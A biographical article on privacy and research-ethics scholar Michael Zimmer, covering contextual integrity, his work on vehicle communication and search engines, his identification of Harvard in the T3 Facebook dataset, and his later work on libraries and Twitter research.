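# Michael Zimmer: a career in information ethics and data ethics

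## Doctorate at New York University and fellowship at Yale, to 2008

Michael Zimmer is an American scholar of privacy and research ethics. He directs the Center for Data Ethics at Marquette University in Milwaukee and is a professor of computer science there. He came to Marquette in 2019 after a year at Yale Law School and then eleven years at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, according to the CV on his website (Zimmer, 2026).

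Zimmer's field goes by several overlapping names. Information ethics is the study of moral questions that arise when people collect, organise, share and use information. Internet research ethics more narrowly concerns what researchers owe the people whose online words, profiles and behaviour they study. Data ethics covers moral questions in gathering, analysing and acting on data about people, including in AI systems. At American institutions, a committee called the institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects. Zimmer started from a question about privacy and came to most of this later.

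### Training

Zimmer earned his first degree, in marketing, from the University of Notre Dame in 1994. He then earned an M.A. in Media Ecology in 2002 and a Ph.D. in Media, Culture and Communication in 2007, both from New York University (NYU). From 2004 to 2007 he was also a student fellow at the Information Law Institute of NYU's law school.

Media ecology treats media as environments that shape how people think and live. The cultural critic Neil Postman founded the NYU programme, and Zimmer's dissertation draws throughout on Postman's idea that a society strikes a Faustian bargain with each new technology, losing something in return for what it gains. "Technology giveth and technology taketh away," Postman told a meeting of German computer scientists in 1990, in a speech that Zimmer later quoted at length. The remark is a reason to look for what a new tool takes away, but not a way to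 decide whether a particular change in who knows what about whom is a loss. For that, Zimmer relied on the work of his dissertation adviser, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Zimmer wrote in a 2008 advertisement for a research post with her that he could not say enough about how he had benefited from working with her.

### Contextual integrity

Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. She devised the theory to address privacy in public, which older theories handled badly. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 1)*, the first of four blog posts explaining the theory, Zimmer (2005) gave three reasons why scholars had neglected this problem. Most of them tied privacy to a private sphere, so a violation of privacy in a public street sounded paradoxical. When they weighed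 privacy against other interests, facts gathered in public seemed too trivial to outweigh those interests. For example, nobody minds much if a grocer knows what one shopper bought. Finally, the problem had hardly existed until recently, because nobody could record everyone's daily movements. Cheap storage and large linked databases made such recording possible and allowed trivial facts to be combined into a detailed portrait of a person.

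Nissenbaum (2004) gave the first full statement of the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. She dropped the division between public and private information. She used the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice" to describe social life as many distinct contexts, such as medicine, friendship, banking and worship, each with its own norms about information. Two kinds of norm mattered in this version, and Zimmer (2005) explained both with everyday cases in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*.

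- **Norms of appropriateness** settle what kind of information people may reveal, or ask for, in a context. A patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about an investment portfolio; with a financial adviser it is the other way round. Even in Times Square, Zimmer wrote, it is inappropriate to ask a stranger's name.
- **Norms of distribution** settle where the information may go next. Friends tell each other nearly everything, so the norms of appropriateness between them are loose, but a friend who passes a confidence to a third person has still done wrong.

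Breaching either norm violates privacy. Nissenbaum argued that public surveillance is an injustice, and even a form of tyranny, when it violates contextual integrity.

In that version, "distribution" covered who passes the information on, who gets it, and on what terms. Later versions separated these. By 2008 Zimmer was using a formulation from a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Adam Barth and colleagues, and Nissenbaum (2019) gives the settled list of five parameters in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. A full description of any flow of information has to name the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it passes). Transmission principles include confidentiality, consent, legal compulsion, and reciprocity, where each side learns about the other.

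When a patient describes her symptoms to a physician in confidence, she is both the subject and the sender of the information, the physician is the recipient, the symptoms are the type of information, and confidentiality is the principle governing the flow. If the information goes to an insurance company instead, or is sold to the highest bidder, the flow is different and needs its own justification, even though the symptoms are the same. Nissenbaum applies this reasoning to a familiar defence of street cameras, that any passer-by could see the people on film. Those people can see a passer-by in return, but not the person behind the camera. A theory that sorts information only into public and private cannot account for this loss of reciprocity.

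Contextual integrity judges new practices by existing norms, so it may simply favour whatever people already do. Zimmer acknowledged in a footnote that it carries a presumption for the status quo. Nissenbaum answers that the norms must be legitimate, and that the purposes and values of a context, such as curing the sick in medicine, give grounds for accepting some new flows of information and rejecting others. She has also conceded that she did not emphasise those purposes enough in her earlier work. The theory is therefore best read as a two-step test. A mismatch with existing norms raises what Zimmer called a "red flag", but judging the new practice wrong also requires an argument about values. Zimmer has continued to use the theory, later applying it to researchers' own handling of personal data, and *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*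 (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) is a guide for others who want to use it.

### Cars that broadcast

Zimmer first applied the theory at length to vehicle safety communication, which engineers were developing in the early 2000s. Cars would form temporary wireless networks with each other and with roadside equipment to warn drivers of hazards and predict collisions. *Personal Information and the Design of Vehicle Safety Communication Technologies* (Zimmer, 2005), presented at a graduate conference in Washington, explained that each car would automatically send a message ten times a second with its location, speed and other readings, and potentially a unique identification number. He took the work to two conferences in the Netherlands that July, and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the main article the same year.

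Zimmer's (2005) analysis in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 3)* begins with what other people on the road could already learn: roughly what the occupants look like, the make and colour of the car, its direction and approximate speed, and its licence plate. All of this was appropriate to reveal, but there were limits on its distribution. The law prevented a marketing company from obtaining a list of everyone who owned a minivan, and a private investigator from turning a plate number into a name, though a police officer with cause could check whether a car was stolen. There were also what Zimmer called natural barriers, because an observer had to be standing in the right place, could look closely at only a few cars, and would lose most of them in traffic.

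The design affects both appropriateness and distribution. On appropriateness, Zimmer (2005) pointed to precision. A transmitted number leaves no doubt about whether someone misread the plate. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 4)* also covered toll tags, GPS units and the "black boxes" that store a car's acceleration, braking, throttle position and steering angle, where a bystander could only guess at the speed. The design also removes natural barriers to distribution. A roadside receiver can log every car that passes, and a chain of receivers can follow one car for miles. Because the records are digital, their owner can easily search them and pass them to insurers, marketers or government agencies.

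The second charge is stronger, because a plate number hardly becomes a new type of information when a machine reads it without error, although brake and throttle readings arguably are new. But the second charge is still open to objection. Zimmer counted the difficulty of following a car as part of the norms of the road, and a sceptic could answer that a difficulty is not a rule, since nobody ever promised drivers that they would be hard to follow. The first of his posts offers a basis for a reply, which is that people had come to count on being practically anonymous in public and had arranged their lives accordingly. The main dispute is whether that expectation amounts to an entitlement, and American courts at the time were deciding it against drivers. In *Surveillance in Spheres of Mobility*, Zimmer (2006) cited a New York ruling that police needed no warrant for the black-box record of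 a car's last five seconds before a crash, because the driver had "knowingly exposed" his driving to the public. A federal judge had said much the same about a GPS device that police had secretly attached to a suspect's car.

Zimmer wanted the designers to act while the technical standards were still open, so that engineers could build the system to support the existing norms of the road instead of repairing it afterwards. He asked them to settle first what identifying information a car would transmit, who could receive it, whether anyone could archive the transmissions, and whether a driver could switch the system off. They also had to decide who would own the data, whether an insurer may see how someone takes a curve, and what access the police would have. He did not object to the safety applications themselves. In the abstract of his journal article *Surveillance, privacy and the ethics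 of vehicle safety communication technologies*, he set the goal as safer roads without the loss of privacy in public.

The later study *Privacy challenges of automated vehicles* used survey data from South Korea and found that, once it took the theory's parameters into account, people's demographics and social goals explained much less of their attitudes to privacy in automated vehicles. That supports the idea that drivers care about who gets which data and on what terms, though a survey of attitudes cannot show which data flows are right. In 2019 Nissenbaum pointed to a gap in the theory. She wrote that raw signals such as bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning of their own, and so fall outside the theory's norms. Much of the data a car broadcasts is of this kind.

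### The perfect search engine

By 2006 Zimmer's work on roads had become half of a larger project. That year the National Science Foundation gave him a $12,000 dissertation grant for work on personal information on "the transportation and information superhighways". He linked the two through what he called spheres of mobility. People move through physical space on roads and through intellectual space in libraries and on the Web, and he argued that the tools that help them move through both spaces also record where they have been.

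The dissertation, *The Quest for the Perfect Search Engine* (Zimmer, 2007), concentrated on the second sphere. In the abstract, Zimmer took the phrase "perfect search engine" from Google, whose co-founder Larry Page had said that such an engine "would understand exactly what you mean and give back exactly what you want". Google's first press release, in 1999, had also described it as processing and understanding all the information in the world. The ideal therefore combines an index of everything with an understanding of what each person wants.

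The second part requires records, because two people can type the same words and want different things, and to tell them apart an engine has to know something about each person. Zimmer developed this point in *The Externalities of Search 2.0*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in March 2008. "Search 2.0" was his name for the merger of search engines with the social sites of the time, where people posted profiles, photographs and opinions. A search engine that captured what users posted could better predict what they wanted, but this required widespread monitoring of their personal and intellectual activities. Zimmer used the economists' term "externality" for the resulting threat to privacy. The media scholar Vaidhyanathan (2008), who was then writing a critical book about Google, singled out the article on his blog and reprinted its abstract.

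Zimmer's dissertation argues that people had long been free to move through ideas, reading and inquiring without having to answer for it to anyone. Once a company keeps a record of what they look up, they lose that freedom from "answerability and oversight", and with it some of their capacity to decide for themselves what to think and who to be. This is the argument about values that a red flag calls for, and Zimmer supported it with precedents. Libraries had computerised their lending to manage their collections better, which created records of each patron's borrowing that the government could subpoena. Software for protecting copyright had also proved able to monitor what people read, watched and heard.

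Recent news supported his case. In January 2006 Google resisted a Department of Justice demand for search records, and it then emerged that AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft had already complied with similar demands. That August AOL released more than twenty million queries from 658,000 users without properly disguising their identities, and *The New York Times* traced one of them. Even so, commentators and the companies kept repeating that search engines collected no personal information, that people with nothing to hide had nothing to fear, or that users were already giving the same information to somebody else. On this last view, searching Google's scanned books was no different from asking a librarian a question.

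In *Privacy on Planet Google*, an article in the *Journal of Business & Technology Law*, Zimmer (2008) challenged that last defence with a thought experiment. Libby and Netty are thirty-year-old graduate students at NYU, alike in politics, religion, sexuality, health and hobbies. Libby reads printed newspapers, visits the library and writes letters, while Netty uses Google's products for nearly everything. Zimmer followed the two through nine contexts in which they look for information and compared the information flows, one component of the norms at a time.

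The recipients differ most. Libby's details are scattered among a librarian, a bookseller, a broker and others, and sometimes nobody receives them, while Google receives Netty's in every context. A bookshop cashier might guess Libby's politics and her broker might know her age, but no single person knows everything about her. The types of information also differ. Libby leaves fragments, many of them spoken, while Netty leaves complete digital records that are easy to store and hard to dispute. The transmission principles differ as well. Libby chooses what to say each time, her librarians follow a code of ethics, and her telephone and financial companies are subject to privacy laws. Netty has to accept tracking as a condition of using the services, and nearly everything that happens to her data afterwards is governed by Google's own privacy policy, which allowed it to combine data across services.

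This is a good answer to the claim that nothing has changed, mainly because of the first comparison. The librarian and Google may receive the same question, but only Google also holds the asker's e-mail, calendar and share portfolio. The claim about transmission principles is weaker. A defender of Google would say that Netty chose the services, and "compelled" is a strong word for a condition she could have refused. The two women are also deliberately extreme cases, and Zimmer admitted that it was not easy to assess their information flows with any certainty. The comparison also could not show that being recorded had changed what anyone searched for.

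### Values in design

In July 2007, Zimmer presented his dissertation to a summer school for doctoral students and asked the audience for help with what was missing (Zimmer, 2007, *SDP2007 Presentation*). He wanted to work with colleagues who had more empirical training to study how people really used search engines and what harm came of it. He had made only a rough analysis of the cookies and other data that passed between browser and search engine, and wanted a proper one that also covered default settings and interface design. He also needed a good reply to the "nothing to hide" argument, short enough for a television debate.

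The same talk dealt with the difficulty of working with engineers. Besides Postman and Nissenbaum, Zimmer drew on research into values in design, which holds that technical choices can systematically favour some social and ethical values and suppress others. If so, privacy should be debated while engineers are still making those choices. The dissertation therefore combined a conceptual investigation of which values were at stake with a technical investigation of the features that affected them. Zimmer meant it to contribute to "future pragmatic attempts" at a better search engine.

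The standards for the cars were still being written, so a philosopher's questions could in principle reach the people writing them. But Google's search engine already handled more than half of all Web searches, and the company had a commercial interest in the records that Zimmer objected to. He kept working on the problem, and in 2009 he and Noëmi Manders-Huits published an article on the challenges of introducing "ethical intelligence" into technical design communities.

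### The year at Yale

In December 2005, Zimmer attended a symposium on the regulation of search engines held by the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School for the study of law and information technology. He gave a talk there in 2006 on his dissertation in progress, and joined the centre for 2007–2008 as Microsoft Resident Fellow and postdoctoral associate in law. Microsoft ran a search engine that competed with Google, and Zimmer signed *Privacy on Planet Google* with his Microsoft title. However, his argument predated the fellowship, and he had earlier listed Microsoft among the companies that handed search records to the government without telling the public.

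He used the period mostly to turn the dissertation into publications. Both of the 2008 articles on search date from it, and the *First Monday* piece appeared in a special issue on Web 2.0 that he edited. With the information scientist Amanda Spink he edited *Web Search: Multidisciplinary Perspectives*, also from 2008, and contributed a chapter on Google as an infrastructure for surveillance through data. In the preface, Spink and Zimmer describe him as a scholar of culture and communication, though he now teaches in a computer science department. He also presented the argument in talks in Amsterdam and Maastricht in 2007. The Maastricht talk was about Quaero, a European search engine project, and he followed it with a paper on audiovisual search for the European Audiovisual Observatory.

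The fellowship lasted a year. By the summer of 2007 Zimmer was preparing to look for a job for 2008, and he found one at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He has remained an affiliated fellow of the Information Society Project, and returned in 2009 to speak at its symposium on libraries and the social Web.

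## The Harvard Facebook dataset and the paper "But the data is already public", 2008–2011

In September 2008, during Zimmer's first autumn at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, a group of sociologists released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire college class without naming the college. Eight days later Zimmer announced that the college was Harvard. The case made him widely known, and he analysed it in *But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010), an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*.

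### The dataset

The sociologists called their project "Tastes, Ties, and Time" (T3). Jason Kaufman, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, led a team of four from Harvard and one from the University of California, Los Angeles. *Tastes, ties, and time* (Lewis, Kaufman and colleagues, 2008) describes how they built the dataset. With permission from Facebook and the college, they downloaded the freshman class's profiles on 10 and 11 March 2006 and planned to repeat this each year until the students graduated in 2009. The college gave them a roster with e-mail addresses, and housing records showing who lived with whom. Coders then assigned a race or ethnicity to 99% of the class, using names, photographs and membership of ethnic clubs.

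The class had 1,640 students. Research assistants could view the profiles of 1,446 of them, could find but not open another 152, and could not find the remaining 42. The first of four planned yearly waves of data came out on 25 September 2008, and the last was due in autumn 2011. The Berkman Center's announcement, *Tastes, Ties, and Time*, mentions "approximately 1,700" profiles, which is more than the number of students in the class. The National Science Foundation, which helped fund the project, required its grantees to share their data.

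The scientific case for the dataset was good. Sociologists who study friendship usually have to ask people to name their friends, and people forget some or stop at the number the survey allows. T3 covered nearly everyone in one defined population and recorded several kinds of tie between them, including who posted photographs of whom. Early results showed that friends shared more favourite films, music and books than expected by chance, while students who merely lived in the same building shared slightly fewer. "Our predecessors could only dream of the kind of data we now have," said Nicholas Christakis, one of the team.

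### How Zimmer identified the college

Others doubted that the data were anonymous before Zimmer did. On 29 September Fred Stutzman, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, wrote that a person's network of friends works like a fingerprint. Eszter Hargittai of Northwestern University commented that the list of majors would make the school easy to guess. Zimmer posted his own doubts the next day. In a message headed *Tastes, Ties, and Time*, he asked for reactions from the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), a scholarly society that publishes ethical guidelines for online research.

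Re-identification means working out which person or institution a dataset describes after the names have been removed. Zimmer did this without downloading the dataset, using the researchers' public remarks and their codebook, a freely available document that listed the variables and how many students had each value. He began in *On the "Anonymity" of the Facebook Dataset (Updated)* (Zimmer, 2008) and finished in a second post on 3 October, which set out most of the following steps (Zimmer, 2008).

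1. **Region, type and size.** The announcement placed the university in the northeast, and according to the codebook it was private and co-educational. Zimmer estimated that a class of 1,640 meant between 5,000 and 7,500 undergraduates in all. A search of colleges in New England left Brown, Harvard, Quinnipiac, Suffolk, Tufts, Yale and the University of Hartford.
2. **The assistants.** The researchers had noted that what an assistant could see might depend on students' privacy settings. Zimmer inferred that the assistants belonged to the same university as the students. The simplest arrangement was for the researchers to hire at their own university, Harvard.
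3. **The review board.** An IRB had approved the work without requiring the students' consent. Zimmer thought a board unlikely to do this for students at somebody else's institution.
4. **The majors.** Of the seven colleges, only Harvard appeared to offer majors with names such as "Organismic and Evolutionary Biology" and "Sanskrit and Indian Studies".
5. **The housing system.** In a recorded talk from June 2008, Kaufman said that freshmen chose between one and seven best friends to live with for the rest of college. Harvard freshmen enter a housing lottery in "blocking groups" of two to eight, which is the same number once the student choosing is counted.

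The second and third steps are guesses about how researchers and review boards usually behave. The majors identify the school conclusively, and Zimmer thought they would eventually have been enough without any other clue. For the first step, his 2010 paper gives 13 candidates in its introduction but seven in its body. The blog post cited in both places lists seven, or about 18 with New York and New Jersey included, so 13 looks like a mistake.

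A reader commented on Zimmer's second post that naming the college seemed an unimportant breach. Zimmer replied that the researchers had kept the name secret in nearly every publication, and that the secrecy protected the students. Kaufman, Christakis and Wimmer had likewise written of an "undisclosed American university" in their grant abstract. The codebook listed only one student each from Delaware, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Wyoming, and only one Albanian, one Iranian and one Nepali. Someone who knew the college was Harvard might find such a student in a local newspaper story about her admission, match her to her row in the data, and learn her political views and sexual interests.

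Zimmer did not try to identify individual students, but a reporter later went a little further. In *Harvard Researchers Accused of Breaching Students' Privacy*, published in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Parry (2011) noted that the codebook listed three students from Utah, and he quickly found one by searching a Facebook group for the class. To pick out her row in the dataset, he would still have needed the data and some detail to tell her from the other two.

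Zimmer hesitated to name the university because doing so made the students easier to find, but he decided that a "clarion call" to other researchers was worth the risk. That decision is open to question, since Kaufman was already replying to him and had said he was urging his colleagues to remove the region and type of university. A private message might have led to the same correction, though it would have taught other researchers less.

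### Five protections and their limits

The researchers relied on five protections. Zimmer accepted that they had acted in good faith, but he found a serious limitation in each.

The researchers collected only what each assistant's own Facebook account could open by default. Facebook let students show their profiles to friends only, to everyone in their "network", such as Harvard, or to all users. If a student chose the Harvard network, anyone with a Harvard account could open her profile, but outsiders could not. An assistant with a Harvard account could therefore copy a profile that its owner had closed to outsiders, and the researchers could then share it outside Harvard. They acknowledged in the codebook that a profile was "public" or "private" only from the perspective of the assistant who downloaded it.

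Kaufman defended the project by saying that the team had used only what was available on Facebook, and that privacy filters were not much of an obstacle to anyone determined to get past them. In their article, Lewis and colleagues counted 88.2% of the class, or 1,446 of 1,640 students, as having "public" profiles. That is exactly the number whose profiles the assistants could open, so the figure cannot show how many were open to outsiders. They also reported that 220 students switched from public to private between the first and second waves, which suggests that many students cared about the settings.

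Still, Zimmer showed only that the assistants had probably crossed such a boundary. In the last comment under his post, he asked Kaufman whether anyone had tried to open the same profiles from an account outside the network. Kaufman had raised a harder case in his 2008 talk, in which an assistant who was a student's friend could see even a friends-only profile. He left open whether the team could use it. When Parry asked him three years later, Kaufman declined to discuss who had collected the data.

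The second protection was to delete or encode identifying information. The team removed names, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, and Kaufman said that nobody could connect the remaining data to an identity. Zimmer objected that this followed a narrow American definition of personal information, such as the one in California law, which covers names, social security numbers and similar identifiers. European law also covered information about anyone who could be identified indirectly, through physical, economic, cultural or social characteristics. The T3 data still included gender, ethnicity, home state and major. The team later replaced home states with regions and majors with broad categories such as "humanities", much as Zimmer had advised for the majors. These changes make the lone student from Montana harder to identify, but they don't address Stutzman's point that the pattern of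 friendships is itself distinctive.

The researchers recognised that a student's list of favourite books, films and music was a "cultural fingerprint", so they planned to release only code numbers at first and the titles in 2011. Kaufman explained in his comments that with numbers alone, other sociologists could tell how many tastes two students shared but not what those tastes were. Zimmer answered that a delay only postpones the risk, because researchers go on using datasets for years and students still need privacy after they graduate. A delay has some value, because a list of favourites from 2006 is harder to match to a profile from 2011. However, the researchers also offered early access to some titles, case by case and at their own discretion, which is hard to reconcile with their reason for withholding them.

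The terms of use forbade anyone to identify students or to link the data with other sources that could identify them. Zimmer called this a positive step but noted that people often click through such agreements unread and that the researchers had not explained how they would enforce theirs. The researchers had a stronger defense on this point than he acknowledged. Applicants had to describe their project and the team could refuse them, and fewer than 20 outside researchers had access before distribution stopped, Kevin Lewis told Parry. Zimmer wrote that the data had gone to "the entire world", which was true of the codebook but not of the profiles. Alex Halavais, a communications scholar at Quinnipiac, argued in a comment on Zimmer's first post that these hurdles created "friction", which had been missing when AOL put its users' searches online.

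Zimmer last considered the project's approval by Harvard's IRB. Kaufman said that it was the board's job to protect the students' rights, and that the board had helped the team a lot. He had also explained that Harvard was "on board because we don't actually talk to students". Zimmer questioned whether the board had understood that an assistant's account could get around a privacy setting, or that some students were unique in the data. He tried to find out about the board's deliberations but failed, so he could suggest only a "possible lapse". A Harvard spokesman partly conceded the point to Parry, saying that the federal rules predated the Internet and that boards had little published guidance on new technologies.

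Neither the board nor the team thought that the students had to know about the study. Kaufman said in 2011 that telling them risked "frightening people unnecessarily". Asking for consent would also have left a gap in the network for each student who refused. Halavais mentioned this problem and was otherwise sympathetic to the project, but he was surprised that the IRB had approved it. He wrote that if students would not opt in, perhaps the researchers should not include them.

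### Harm, dignity and the public square

Kaufman asked in his first comment what hackers would want to do with the data, since they could get the same information from Facebook. Zimmer thought this reflected a harm-based theory of privacy, which holds that privacy is safe as long as nobody can use the information to hurt anyone. He preferred a dignity-based theory, drawn from a 1964 article by the legal scholar Edward Bloustein. On this view, it is an affront to students to gather what they wrote for one another in a database for strangers to study, even if nothing further happens to them.

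The distinction matters because, as Parry reported in 2011, no student seemed to have been harmed. If Zimmer is right about dignity, that does not make the project ethical. In section 6.6.3, "Privacy", of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on digital social research, the sociologist Matthew Salganik gives an example that supports Zimmer's view. A public health researcher secretly watches people in the shower to study hygiene during an epidemic. If nobody ever notices, someone who looks only for harm may find nothing wrong, but the researcher has plainly failed to respect those people. Salganik adds that the two sides are not easy to reconcile.

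But the dignity argument is too broad on its own. It would count against the T3 dataset even with perfect anonymisation, and it could count against a historian who reads old letters. To distinguish these cases, Zimmer needs the norms of contextual integrity, which depend partly on what people expect. The student from Utah told Parry that she posted nothing she would not want an employer or her grandmother to see, and she was not worried about her own data. But she objected to the assistants' special access and thought the researchers should have informed the class. Zimmer also argued from harm, warning that an employer might discriminate against a student because of what the data revealed.

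Kaufman also compared the research to sitting in a public square and taking notes on passers-by, which does not require their consent. Zimmer called this a false comparison. An observer in a square sees whoever happens to be there, cannot watch everyone at once, and has to guess at age or ethnicity from appearances. The T3 team had a list of names, looked for every member of the class, came back each year, and recorded politics, sexual interests and friendships that such an observer could not see.

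Zimmer had earlier made this argument from natural barriers about cars, and it has the same weakness here, because observation does not become wrong just by being more efficient. His case is stronger on two other differences. Facebook let students keep outsiders out, which people in a public square cannot do. The T3 team also gave its records to others, while Kaufman's observer only takes notes. In his reply to Kaufman, Zimmer wrote that he would not be surprised if an IRB required consent before someone published such detailed notes on people in a park.

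The claim that the data were "already public" is also weaker than either man noticed in that exchange. The housing records came from the college, which had collected them for its own administration. Coders judged each student's race or ethnicity, and Lewis and colleagues used official college photographs for students who had no Facebook account. The dataset therefore included students who had posted nothing, and they could also appear in the network when a friend named them in a photograph. Two coders agreed on race or ethnicity 95% of the time in a trial on 100 profiles, but students could not correct them when both were wrong. Zimmer did list the reuse of housing records as a privacy violation in its own right, along with the students' inability to see or correct what the researchers held on them.

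### Withdrawal

The researchers had stopped approving requests for the data by 8 October 2008. In March 2009 they announced on the access page that they expected to resume within two or three weeks, but that October the data were still offline while they took "further steps" to protect the students. Zimmer read these notices as a sign that he had named the right college. Kaufman would not confirm the college's identity to Parry in 2011. By then the researchers were still using the data but had not settled on a secure way to share them, and Lewis had received more than 200 requests since the release ended. The outside researchers who had obtained the first wave presumably still had their copies.

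Kaufman accused his critics of behaving like "academic paparazzi". The label does not suit Zimmer very well, since he pursued no student and worked from what the researchers had published. In his paper, he wrote that he did not wish to condemn the researchers, and he thanked Kaufman for his feedback. He recommended that such projects include people from other disciplines, since Kaufman had said that his team were "sociologists, not technologists" and had not consulted privacy experts. He also wanted better education for IRBs and more attention to online research in methods courses.

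This was a loss to other scholars. Halavais compared such a dataset to kryptonite because researchers who used it put their own ethical standing at risk. Facebook had also become stricter about sharing data. Cameron Marlow, its head of data science, told Parry that if the project were starting in 2011, the work would take place on Facebook's servers and the company would be unlikely to release any data, because social-network data are "almost impossible to anonymize".

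### Salganik's assessment

Salganik uses T3 as one of three main cases in the ethics chapter of *Bit by Bit*. In section 6.2.2, "Tastes, Ties, and Time", he credits the data with new knowledge about how social networks form and reports Zimmer's charge that the team failed to meet ethical research standards. He judges the study less harshly than Zimmer does, though he agrees that the researchers used students' data without their consent or awareness, which conflicts with the principle of respect for persons. That is one of four principles he applies, and he writes in section 6.4.1, "Respect for Persons", that violating it does not automatically make a study impermissible. The researchers could have sought some form of consent before or after the study.

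In his discussion of risks and benefits in *Bit by Bit* (section 6.4.2, "Beneficence"), Salganik suggests that the team could have added safeguards when it released the data, but does not say that it should have. He takes the IRB's approval as a sign that the procedures fitted common practice at the time. This is compatible with Zimmer's criticism of the board, because common practice may have been inadequate.

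Zimmer and Salganik differ more over what should happen to such data. Zimmer wrote that if the lists of tastes threatened students' privacy, the team should not release them. Salganik cites Zimmer's paper in Bit by Bit's *6.6.2 Understanding and managing informational risk* as evidence that skilled people misjudge the risk in what they release, and he advises researchers to treat all data as potentially identifiable and potentially sensitive. But he also thinks some critics of data sharing ignore its benefits. He favours a "walled garden", in which only people who meet certain criteria and accept certain rules can use the data. T3 already had some of these controls in its applications and terms of use, and the main exception was its open codebook. In one exercise in Bit by Bit's *Activities*, students read Zimmer's paper and then rewrite Kaufman's public comments using the book's ethical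 principles.

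## Teaching and research at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, 2008–2019

Zimmer wrote his paper on the Harvard data as an assistant professor in Milwaukee's School of Information Studies. He joined the school in 2008, became an associate professor in 2014 and left in 2019. According to his CV, he taught courses on information technology ethics, information privacy and "Search Engine Society", and he directed the PhD programme in 2015–2016. He also began the kind of empirical work that he had told the summer school in 2007 was missing from his dissertation.

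Two of Zimmer's doctoral students became regular collaborators. Anna Lauren Hoffmann wrote her master's thesis under him and finished her doctorate in 2014 with him as co-chair of her committee. Nicholas Proferes finished his doctorate in 2015. Both published with Zimmer before they graduated, Hoffmann on "oversharing" and reputation online and Proferes on privacy on Twitter.

### The Center for Information Policy Research

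Much of this work took place at the Center for Information Policy Research, which the School of Information Studies had set up in 1998. The copyright lawyer Tomas Lipinski founded it, according to the Milwaukee Courier's *Tomas Lipinski named new dean of UWM's School of Information Studies* (2014). The center's website lists its subjects as intellectual property, privacy, intellectual freedom, access to information, censorship and internet law. The center ran lectures and fellowships and advised outside organisations.

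Zimmer (2011) announced in *Co-Director of Center for Information Policy Research* that he and his colleague Joyce Latham were taking over the center from Elizabeth Buchanan, who had left for another Wisconsin campus. Their first events included a symposium on WikiLeaks and internet security and a discussion of WikiLeaks at a suburban public library. Zimmer became sole director in 2012 and held the post until he left the university.

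### Privacy in libraries

In his comparison of Libby and Netty, Zimmer had treated librarians as people who keep readers' questions private. But libraries were now adopting the social Web's interactive tools under the name "Library 2.0", and many of these tools worked by recording what patrons did. He called this a possible "Faustian bargain", a phrase he took from Postman. The American Library Association's Office of Intellectual Freedom gave him $47,076 in 2011 to survey librarians about their attitudes and behaviour on information privacy. *Library Quarterly* published the results in 2014 as *Librarian attitudes regarding information and Internet privacy*.

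Zimmer's argument depended on librarians' attitudes to privacy, which the survey measured. If librarians did not care about privacy, their code of ethics would be a poor safeguard for Libby. But even a librarian who cares a great deal may work with a catalogue that an outside company runs. Zimmer and Katie Chamberlain Kritikos addressed this problem in a 2017 article on BiblioCommons, a cloud-based service for public libraries. The same year, Zimmer received $90,150 from the Institute of Museum and Library Services for field guides and meetings on library values and privacy, a project he ran with Bonnie Tijerina of the research institute Data & Society.

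He also wrote a 2015 article for *First Monday* about the Library of Congress's plan to archive Twitter. The plan connected the argument about readers' privacy with the argument about research data, because a library was itself collecting what people had posted in public. By the end of 2017 the Library had decided to archive tweets only selectively.

### The Zuckerberg Files

In October 2013 Zimmer and his colleagues opened the Zuckerberg Files, an archive of the public statements of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. The idea came up over drinks at a conference, according to Carson's interview with Hoffmann on *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*. The group thought it a pity that users could see so little of Facebook when it could see so much of them. With help from research assistants, they collected all the public statements they could find, including interviews, videos and posts on Zuckerberg's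 Facebook page.

The project restores some of the reciprocity that Nissenbaum found missing from street cameras. Contextual integrity can reconcile it with Zimmer's earlier work, in which he had spent five years objecting to researchers who copied people's words because they were "already public". A chief executive who talks to reporters about his company expects them to print what he says and others to hold him to it. Collecting Zuckerberg's posts on his own page is harder to justify, but he also used those to speak for the company.

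Zimmer first used the archive in a February 2014 essay for *The Washington Post*, *Mark Zuckerberg's theory of privacy*. CNN had reported the month before that Zuckerberg rarely mentioned the word "privacy". Hoffmann, Proferes and Zimmer published a longer analysis in *New Media & Society* in 2016. They took its title from Zuckerberg's phrase about making the world "more open and connected", and examined how his language constructed both Facebook and "its users". Carson says the archive shows a narrative that Zuckerberg "repeats and repeats", and that this may affect what the public believes. Zuckerberg's speeches are good evidence of how he wanted people to see the company, but they cannot show whether people came to see it that way, or how Facebook made its decisions in private.

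### What Twitter researchers reported

After criticising a single project in 2010, Zimmer surveyed a whole field with Proferes in *A topology of Twitter research* (2014). They classified several hundred published papers that used Twitter data by discipline, method and discussion of ethics. Very few mentioned any ethics review. *Aslib Journal of Information Management*, which published the article, named it an outstanding paper in 2015.

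A project may have had ethics review even if the paper does not mention it, and many of these researchers probably had no duty to seek it. American rules count a study as human subjects research if the researcher deals with people directly or obtains identifiable private information about them, so many IRBs regard public tweets as outside their remit. The review of these papers therefore suggested that the rules did not cover most of this research, rather than that researchers were breaking them on a large scale. Zimmer spent much of the following decade studying why.

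### Conceptual gaps

He had been giving talks on that question since at least 2010, when he spoke on "conceptual gaps" to the committee that advises the US health department on human research. In 2012 he and Buchanan wrote the entry on internet research ethics for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. In *New Entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Zimmer (2012) hoped that the entry would make the issues better known. In *Resource on "Internet Research Ethics" in SEP*, he told the members of AoIR that it was meant to be descriptive and not to offer specific guidance. He and Buchanan have revised it three times, most recently in July 2025.

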